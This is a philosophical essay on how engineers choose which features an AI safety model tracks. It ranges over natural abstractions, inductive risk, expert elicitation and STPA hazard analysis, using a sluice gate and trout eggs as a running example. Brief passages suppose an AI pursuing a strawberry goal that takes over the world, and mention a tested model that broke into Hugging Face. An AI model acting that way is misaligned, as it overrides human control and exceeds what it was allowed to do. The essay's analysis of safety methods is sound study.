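The two cats share two descriptions, "a cat" and "an object". The tabby and the cushion also share two, "not black" and "an object". The black cat and the cushion share two as well, so by this count a cat is as much like a cushion as it is like another cat. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² descriptions, because a shared description must apply to both members of the pair and may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2 objects. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives this figure.

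By the same arithmetic, any two different states of a kitchen differ on exactly half of all possible descriptions. An impact penalty that counted every description equally would therefore be as large for moving a spoon as for hurting the cat. Designers avoid this only by choosing which descriptions to count or how much weight to give each one.

Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls Watanabe's conclusion "barely believable" and looks for a premise to reject. One candidate is the assumption that every description stands for a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong held that if "red" and "round" are both properties of some object, then "red and round" is a property too, but "red or round" is not. Blumson shows that this rule excludes too much. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and round", which is an "or" description,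 so the rule can allow "red" only if it is the same property as "red and round". By the same reasoning, "round" is also that property. Every object would then have only one property, and no two different objects would have anything in common.

Blumson's solution is to keep all the descriptions and weight them. If "a cat" weighs ten and every other description weighs one, the two cats score 11, and the tabby and the cushion score 2. Nelson Goodman thought the weights reflect what is important to people, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson's solution works on either view, so it doesn't settle which is right.

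Imafuku's weights look more objective because each description counts for more the shorter the computer program that picks out the objects it fits. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Goodman had already shown how much the choice of language can matter. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. To people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would be the complicated one. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as two examples of the same dependence on language. Even in a sensible language, brevity is a poor guide to importance, since "the door is shut" is shorter than "the cat has a broken rib" but less important.

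### Natural abstractions

The ugly duckling theorem covers every logically possible description, but Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed that the physical world favours some of them. In a box of bouncing balls, any small uncertainty about the balls' positions grows until it ruins every prediction except those about quantities that stay fixed, such as the number of balls and their total energy. Someone outside the box can therefore ignore the positions and predict almost as well.

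Wentworth hypothesizes that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that is relevant far away from the system. He also hypothesizes that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as "tree", and that a wide variety of minds, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same ones. If this is right, a capable AI will have something close to our concept of a cat whether or not an engineer listed cats as a feature to track.

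Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be available to another. In the theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything that connects the observations. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions.

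- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is their standard example. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough to find it. Apart from the temperature, the details of one portion give no information about the other.

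The theorem is that Alice can be sure of computing Λ from Bob's variable, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, each observation alone determines it, so Λ is part of what connects the observations, and Bob's variable must account for everything that connects them. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice can then be sure of computing Λ only if X₁ alone determines it, and by the same argument X₂ alone must determine it too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version in which the conditions hold only approximately.

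Natural latents don't always exist, and whether one exists depends on the observations. For example, the number of living trout eggs in one patch of gravel isn't a natural latent over stretches of river, because nobody can work it out by looking at another stretch. It might be one over a series of close photographs of that patch. But the theorem starts from observations that Alice and Bob already share, so somebody first has to decide to photograph the gravel.

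### What the evidence shows so far

Wentworth offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim. An early test, described in the discussion of Wentworth's post, used random networks of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information the regions shared had only about three to ten dimensions, which supports the claim about short summaries. The test couldn't show whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

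More evidence comes from comparing trained neural networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two statistical effects had exaggerated the similarity. Some common similarity scores rise by chance when a network represents each item with more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other (1,152 pairs for networks with 24 and 48 layers) and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks are deeper.

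To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions. They recalculated the scores, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent agreement on the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement on which items are close neighbours survived. Chance adds little to that second measure, because if each of 1,001 items has ten neighbours, two unrelated networks will share about 1 per cent of those neighbours.

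*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this result, showing that correcting for the search over layers can by itself remove the signs of overall agreement. The larger claim therefore remains open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained models scored 0.864 on one similarity measure and trained models 0.612. Some of the similarity between models evidently comes from their shared design rather than from what they have learned about the world.

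Another reason for caution is that language models learn from text people wrote, so they may copy human abstractions without finding them independently, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues. Copied abstractions would still be useful to an engineer who wants a model to understand the word "cat", but they would be weak evidence that the concept matches a category in nature. World models that predict the results of actions would be a better test for safety purposes, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among them as largely unexplored.

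### Prediction and safety

If the hypothesis is entirely true, an AI shares our concepts of cat, cushion and trout egg. Does it follow that a safety abstraction should include all three?

Wentworth's answers suggest that relevance is not purely a matter of fact. When readers objected that different cultures use different concepts, Wentworth replied that values help determine which natural abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available. People who have never seen snow don't need the concept, but they can learn it. Wentworth also considered an AI with a perfect definition of "a strawberry on a plate". It would actually produce the strawberry, but it might take over the world and knock over vases in the process.

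One reader compared abstraction to compressing a file. The best compression method depends on what someone wants from the file only when some information must be lost, and safety abstractions always lose some. If a model of a river has room for only one more yes-or-no feature, an engineer may have to choose between recording "the water is over the flood line" and "the gravel has shifted". A summary of what matters far from the river would include the flood line, but an angler would want to know about the gravel.

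Defenders of natural abstractions can fairly answer that people mostly care about things like cats and trees, which are among the clearest examples of natural abstractions, and hardly ever about the position of one molecule. This makes the engineer's job much easier because it leaves perhaps thousands of candidates instead of an endless number, but the engineer still has to choose among them. Even designers who care only about performance have to choose. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts world models by six roles, such as predicting events or finding what an agent can control, and what a model keeps or discards depends on its role.

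Networks might also converge on a distinction that people have no adequate description for, a possibility that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises. Engineers could then track the distinction accurately but have no way to ask anyone whether it matters.

### Inductive risk

An engineer might accept all this and still hope to keep values out of the technical work by letting other people say what they care about and then finding out whether the gate affects it. This is a version of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and how society uses the answers, but should not influence how scientists judge the evidence.

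Richard Rudner attacked that ideal in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He pointed out that people should demand much better evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Here is Rudner's argument adapted to the decision to drop a feature F from a safety abstraction.

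1. Whoever drops F accepts the claim that the omission is safe.
2. No amount of evidence makes that claim certain.
3. So whoever drops F must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to drop a feature that matters, compared with keeping one that doesn't.
5. How bad those mistakes would be is partly an ethical question.
6. Dropping F therefore involves an ethical judgement, even if nobody notices making it.

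An invented example shows how much the fourth step can matter. An ecologist puts the chance that the sluice gate will destroy this year's trout eggs at p = 4 per cent. A camera that would prevent the loss costs K = £2,000. If H is the cost of losing the eggs, tracking the gravel is worthwhile when pH > K, or p > K/H. The anglers put H at £200,000, so they would want the camera at any chance above 1 per cent. The water company counts only a likely fine of £20,000, so it would want one only above 10 per cent. At 4 per cent, the anglers would want the camera and the company would not, even if they agreed completely about the river.

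Uber's engineers made a value judgement when they delayed emergency braking by one second to reduce false alarms. Facts about the sensors could not determine how many false alarms were worth avoiding at the risk of one late stop.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the evidence itself in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her cases, pathologists who examined the same liver slides from dioxin-exposed rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990 disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour will tend to exaggerate the danger, and counting none will tend to understate it. Someone deciding which patches of gravel in a photograph count as "disturbed" faces the same choice, well before anyone calculates a probability.

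In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas sets a limit on this role for values. They may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, which she calls an indirect role, but they must not serve as evidence, which would be a direct role at the wrong stage. An engineer may ask for a second survey because lost eggs would be hard to replace, but may not report that the gate is harmless just to please the client. Douglas also holds that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, so they must consider the consequences of a mistake.

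### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step, arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a claim is and let other people decide what to do about it. This helps because one finding may serve many decisions in which mistakes have very different consequences. The ecologist would report the 4 per cent, and the anglers, the company and perhaps a regulator would argue about the camera.

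Rudner had anticipated the move. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 4 per cent has accepted the claim that 4 per cent is the right figure, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. I don't think this settles the matter, since a person can be 4 per cent confident of something without accepting any further claim about that confidence. Douglas's slides are a bigger problem for Jeffrey. The pathologist could in principle give every slide a probability too, and so could whoever prepared the samples or set up the microscope, but at some point people have to treat something as given or they will never finish.

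Even so, Jeffrey's division of labour seems right for a feature that is already under consideration. Engineers can use structured methods to elicit probabilities from experts, publish the range, and say which doubtful cases they counted. The anglers and the company can then both use the figure. It would be a bad mistake to discard that much agreement because the last few judgements behind it are not perfectly neutral.

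### When the variable was never there

Jeffrey's reply depends on having a claim that someone can assign a probability to. Suppose the world model records only the water level and the position of the gate. The model can give the probability that the town will flood, but it gives no probability that the eggs will die, which is different from giving a probability of zero. A council that reads of a 0.1 per cent chance of flooding can't tell from that figure that the model leaves out the eggs.

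Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg describe a milder form of this problem in *Values and evidence: how models make a difference* (2018). Scientists often use a model, shaped by their earlier priorities, in place of background knowledge when they estimate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. If a team spent two years getting the town's water level right and a fortnight on the gravel, any probability it later reports about the gravel reflects that choice, even if everyone on the team is honest and careful. Parker and Winsberg say correcting for this influence is often infeasible. They don't think it makes wishful thinking especially likely, since people who care most about flooding may end up knowing more about floods.

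Stephanie Harvard and Winsberg go further in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (2022) by separating endorsing a fact from deciding how to represent something. "The gate will not harm the eggs" is true or false, whereas "Our model will have no variable for eggs" is a decision, which one can assess by asking whether the resulting model is adequate for its purpose. They call the danger of getting such decisions wrong "representational risk" and treat it as no less important than inductive risk.

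Their distinction fills a gap in the adapted version of Rudner's argument. Step one assumes that whoever drops F has considered F and accepted that the omission is safe. The engineers who never thought of trout didn't accept any claim about them. Yet their model still embodies a choice, with the same consequences for the river as if they had left trout out deliberately.

Engineers could try to rescue Jeffrey's approach by reserving some probability for whatever the model leaves out, much as Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a chance ε that the model is wrong at each step. This is good practice for predictions the model already makes. But the council can't tell from "there is a 1 per cent chance that we missed something" whether the missing thing is a clutch of eggs or a crack in the dam, so nobody can say how much it would matter. Publishing a list of omissions helps more, although it can't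 include what nobody thought of. Chang and colleagues disclosed that they had left hygiene out of their robot benchmark, so a reader who cares about hygiene can object.

A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that values were always allowed to influence the choice of subject. On this view, deciding to model floods is like deciding to study floods, and the science that follows can still be neutral. I think this is largely correct, but the defender has then conceded that values can influence the decision disputed in AI safety, which is what to model. Engineers building a world model often make that decision as though it were a technical detail.

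### What is vague about "safe"

The examples so far have assumed that people can recognize a harm, but it is unclear how many trout eggs a gate can wash away and still be safe for trout. One egg in ten thousand is surely too few to worry about and nine thousand is too many, but for some numbers in between, people hesitate to say whether the gate is safe.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and asks when the heap stops being a heap. They connect each of three philosophical accounts of vagueness to a way AI researchers look for feedback. The last column of the table follows from the accounts themselves.

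| Account | The boundary of "safe" | Feedback it favours | Who should draw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Exists, but is unknown | Learning people's preferences from what they do | Whoever is best placed to discover it |
| Semantic indeterminism | Is undecided until a community agrees on it | Checking for equitable outcomes | The community, which may differ from the one next door |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Has no objective basis, because the values at stake are incomparable | Refusal of a design | Those who will live with the result, since no expert can rank the options for them |

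If the boundary is unknown, an ecologist might find that the trout population recovers from losses of up to 30 per cent and collapses after larger ones. Setting the boundary would then be mostly a matter of research. Dobbe and colleagues object that learning preferences from behaviour works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where watching people closely enough would do harm.

If the town hasn't decided where the line between safe and unsafe releases falls, surveying the river won't reveal it. One town might decide that a release is safe if the fish recover within a year, and another might insist on no visible loss, without either misunderstanding the word "safe". Engineers who pick a number on the town's behalf are setting a rule for it, even if they think they are measuring something.

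The third account applies when operating the gate sometimes means choosing between harming the eggs and flooding a few cellars. If the two options were exactly equal in value, reducing the cellar damage by £50 would make flooding the cellars the better choice, but many people would still be torn. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, yet people can still compare them and choose for a reason. Dobbe and colleagues build on this idea. But Chang was writing about one person's choice, while the choice here affects many people along the river, some with much more power than others.

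A dispute over Amazon's face recognition software shows how the accounts can overlap. In an earlier version of their paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) describe a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and a disproportionate 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour. Amazon answered that the testers had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a serious task.

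Part of this was a question of fact, because anyone could rerun the test at the higher threshold and count the errors. Another part was undecided, because Amazon judged the product by its agreements with customers, the civil liberties group judged it by what the public is entitled to expect from the police, and they shared no standard for choosing between the two. Some critics wouldn't accept the software at any threshold, even with a lower error rate, because they object to a machine ranking faces at all.

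Dobbe and colleagues don't endorse any of the three accounts. They want developers to find out which kind of disagreement they have, and to give affected people a way to dissent while the design can still change. They apply this to the choice of features, where a model may omit something people would have wanted to argue about, or include something in a form that shuts out an objection. If no agreement is possible, they say, not building the system should remain an option.

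This is good advice, but it is easier to follow for a face recognition contract than for a model with thousands of features. It would help to ask first whether the two sides would agree if they had the same data. If so, the engineers should collect the data; otherwise, they should stop treating the dispute as a measurement problem. The answer may be unclear until someone has paid to collect the data, and a company that prefers not to act can always ask for another study.

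### Moral realists and anti-realists

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes, others that they are true only relative to a person's or culture's standards, and others that they are all false.

Suppose the anglers and the water company agree on every fact about the gate, including how the trout will fare and what everyone will feel about it, but the company still says the eggs don't matter. For a realist, one side may still be wrong about a further, moral fact. Relevance would then be entirely a matter of fact, although no instrument would detect the moral part. For an anti-realist who thinks moral claims express attitudes, the two sides want different things and there is no further fact to discover.

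A realist can treat an angler's complaint as evidence that may be unreliable, and may decide that the angler is mistaken. Many anti-realists see the complaint as one of the attitudes that the parties have to reconcile. For them, calling it mistaken makes sense only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with something else the angler wants. Realists don't have to believe in a single ranking of all values. They can say it is true that the eggs and the cellars are on a par.

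The dispute between realists and anti-realists about value matters less for who should choose the features. Realism gives engineers no special authority, because knowing how water moves through a gate doesn't qualify someone to judge what a trout is worth. A realist who admits to being fallible has good reason to hear from people with other experiences, and an anti-realist has to hear from them to know which views need reconciling. Relativists have a more practical difficulty. If the trout eggs are relevant by the upstream town's standards but not by the downstream town's, each town may be right by its own standards. But the towns share one gate, so they will need a vote, a veto or some other rule before anyone can program it.

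## What experts can settle

Experts are much better equipped to estimate a quantity that a model already contains than to find out what the model lacks. The ecologist who put the chance of losing the trout eggs at 4 per cent already knew that the eggs were there, and nobody would have asked for that estimate without first thinking of the eggs.

### Three ways to question a panel

The oldest of the three methods is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as its core features. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser removes the names and sends everyone the full range of answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. Because the experts don't know who wrote what, a junior ecologist can disagree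 with a famous professor. But answers can also converge because experts get tired of disagreeing.

*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) gives instructions for a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their answers and make a second, private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experts don't have to agree, and that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording.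 For example, one ecologist may take "destroy the eggs" to mean all of them, and another only half.

Roger Cooke's classical model for combining experts' answers gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty, whereas a plain average weights every expert equally.

1. The organiser writes calibration questions from the experts' field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
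2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to be above or below, and one it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.
3. These numbers mark out four bins, and the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The organiser counts how often it actually does.
4. The organiser scores each expert for accuracy and for informativeness, and multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.
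5. The experts answer the real question in the same format, and the organiser takes the weighted average of their probability distributions.

In a real calibration question from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that American inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but the midpoint of their combined distributions was close to 200, whether or not the organisers weighted the experts.

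Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If N is the number of questions, sₖ the share of true answers that landed in bin k, and pₖ the share that should have, then

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one did by chance. The organiser calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how tightly an expert concentrates probability, compared with spreading it evenly over the plausible range.

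Suppose three ecologists answer ten calibration questions about egg losses at other gates. The bin counts, information scores and final estimates below are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Ecologist | True answers in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Chance of losing the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 57% | 3% |
| Beth | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 | 25% |
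| Carla | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 43% | 5% |

Beth gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them six times in ten, rather than the expected one or so. The panel's answer is about 4 per cent with Beth below the cut-off, but would be 11 per cent with equal weights. The water company wanted a camera on the gravel only if the chance was above 10 per cent, so whether it bought one would depend on the choice of weights.

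### Does weighting the experts help?

Analysts seldom learn the true answer to the question they put to a panel, so they test the classical model on calibration questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The performance-weighted panel scored higher than the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, the performance-weighted panel scored higher in 42.

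It won by giving narrower ranges. Its accuracy score on the held-back questions was a little lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights in the 49 studies. Which is better depends on the use. Someone setting a safety margin may prefer the wider, more accurate range that equal weights give.

Cooke invented the method, and these tests use its own scoring rule, but a simpler measure also favours it. Colson and Cooke cite earlier work in which the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from reshuffling the same few dozen studies, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In four of the 33 newer studies, equal weights did better at every split size.

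The case against relying on a single specialist is stronger. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Ten questions may be too few to tell which experts are good. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The questions also need to be independent. If all ten concern gates on one river in one unusually wet winter, a single surprise can make most of an expert's answers wrong. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent when the questions were related. Performance weights are probably more reliable for screening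 out someone as overconfident as Beth than for ranking Amir above Carla.

### Panels on AI risk

SaferAI, a research organisation, has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. In its pilot, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts started from a likelihood of 25 per cent without such help. For each of five security puzzles of increasing difficulty, they then estimated the likelihood if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. Seven experts, in two groups, answered for all five, and the researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

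The fourth puzzle had taken the fastest human team about four hours. After discussing it, three experts in one group gave estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, while two in the other group both said 33. The first group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. They disagreed about what the puzzles left out, so more precise scores wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

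Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different attacks and approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert had to make up to fifty estimates in each of two rounds, so the panel covered only one model, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers also used language models playing assigned roles as simulated experts. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

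All nine models measure harm in dollars. The researchers chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, physical harm and deaths. A panel could perfectly estimate the financial cost of an attack on a hospital without estimating how many patients it would injure.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that finished in November 2025 and ran into a similar limit, which its experts noticed. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave catastrophe within five years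 an average probability above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. They disagreed most about these extreme outcomes.

One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, but none applied directly to AI systems or animals. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. They could do this because they had asked for written reasons as well as numbers.

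### Prompts for finding omissions

Engineers in other industries have long had procedures for finding what a design overlooks. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a design one part at a time and combines quantities such as flow or pressure with a standard set of guide words. For the sluice gate, the combinations might include the following.

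| Guide word | Deviation | What the team asks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water passes the gate | What dries out downstream? |
| More | Water passes faster than planned | What does it wash away? |
| Late | The release comes a month late | What is in the river by then? |
| Other than | Something besides water passes | Where does the silt settle? |

The guide words make people consider situations they would otherwise skip, but the answers still depend on who takes part. If asked what fast water washes away, a hydraulic engineer may say sand and an angler may say fish eggs.

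System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks at commands instead of quantities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. First, the analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. Third, they ask how each command could become unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Fourth, they work out how each of these failures could happen.

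This can reveal dangers that a search for broken parts would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. The gate's sensor may be accurate and its motor may open the gate as commanded, but the water may still sweep the eggs away. For AI, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the requirement that safeguards always match a deployed model's actual capabilities. OpenAI failed to meet a similar requirement during testing when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

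However, STPA's results depend on the list of losses. If the analysts list only flooding, they will never identify "open the gate during spawning" as an unsafe command. Dean and Givan's algorithm for merging states likewise depended on the starting blocks that a person chose.

A trial with language models shows that an analysis can look complete even if it has missed a loss. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), an STPA tool based on Claude Opus 4.8 analysed itself. It produced 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe commands, and linked every command to a hazard and a safety constraint. The paper explains that the software guarantees these links "by construction", because it creates a slot for each combination and then fills it. If the tool had missed a fourteenth loss, all 156 commands would still have been linked. When models from five vendors each applied ordinary STPA to three hardware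 systems, their thoroughness differed by a factor of more than three.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models complete STPA tasks with high accuracy. Its tests used analyses that engineers and researchers had already built, so the result is better evidence that the models can save engineers time than that they can find what engineers miss.

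Comparing methods by coverage is hard because nobody has a full list of hazards to check them against. One solution is to estimate the total with the calculation ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. But this assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two teams of hydraulic engineers will tend to overlook the same hazards, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Language models trained on much the same text may have the same problem.

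### Cumbrian sheep after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and on other British uplands. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the agriculture ministry found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

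The ministry had a reasonable basis for choosing three weeks. Lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 would reach the limit in a week and be below 450 after three, provided it ate no more caesium. Scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium so that new grass would be clean.

That expectation came from research on lowland clay. The hill soils were mostly acidic and rich in organic matter. Caesium stays mobile in such soil, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists had a good figure for how fast a lamb loses caesium, but their prediction didn't account for the difference in soil. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the UK, and the last ended 26 years later.

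Hill farmers could have immediately pointed out another gap in the ministry's plan. It required them to keep their lambs on the farm until the radioactivity fell, but they didn't have enough grass. They normally fatten lambs for three weeks on a small area of better pasture and then sell them. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s, found that officials had ignored what the farmers knew about sheep, the land and the timing of sales. Officials' certainty also reduced trust in the scientists. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

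Wynne's case supports putting people with different kinds of knowledge on the panel much better than it supports preferring laypeople to scientists. It is famous because the experts got it wrong, and a single famous failure can't show how often local people know better. The farmers could have told the ministry that the hills weren't lowland clay, but they didn't know how caesium behaves in peat, and it took soil science to explain why the difference mattered. Some farmers wondered whether the contamination had really come from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, and nobody could answer that from experience of farming. The farmers were also specialists. Nisbet describes choosing when to sell a lamb as a highly sophisticated process that involves expert judgement.

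Scientists learned from it too. In February 1988 a landowners' report claimed that only erosion could reduce the caesium in soil. The government replied that the claim rested on a study of silt loam in the United States, where conditions were "not relevant" to peaty British uplands (Hansard, 1988).

### The limits of expert authority

The restrictions ended largely because of expert measurements. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 found that even people who ate a lot of the affected lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. The Food Standards Agency consulted the public for 12 weeks and lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012. Farmers and shoppers had good reason to defer to the scientists on the dose, because they could not taste caesium in the meat.

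It also makes sense to defer to experts about a feature already in an AI's safety abstraction, such as the chance that a robot arm will hit something in its path. This makes most sense when the experts have answered similar questions accurately and their evidence comes from conditions like those the system will operate in. The scientists' work on clay may have been excellent, but somebody needed to check whether they had done it in similar conditions.

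Experts have much less authority to declare a list of features complete. If ten hydraulic engineers agree that a model of the river lacks nothing important, their agreement is weak evidence, because they trained in the same subject and probably share its blind spots. An angler who reports eggs in the gravel gives them something specific to investigate, and a biologist can check the report in an afternoon. A sensible rule would let almost anyone propose a feature for investigation and let experts reject it only after investigating it.

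Even a perfect survey of the gravel wouldn't determine how much the eggs matter, or how small a risk to them would justify a camera. This is the problem of inductive risk. Saeri and colleagues similarly think better evidence could in principle settle most of the disagreement in their results about who is exposed to AI risks, but not the disagreement about who should be responsible for them, which depends on how people think liability should work. STPA likewise begins with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, and an engineer can't work out who the stakeholders are from knowing how water moves through a gate.

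## Whose interests count

Before analysts can ask the stakeholders which losses to avoid, somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are. Anyone whose interests count in a decision is said to have standing in it. For the sluice gate, standing might be limited to the townspeople whose cellars could flood, or it might extend to the anglers, the trout, and whoever lives by the river a hundred years from now.

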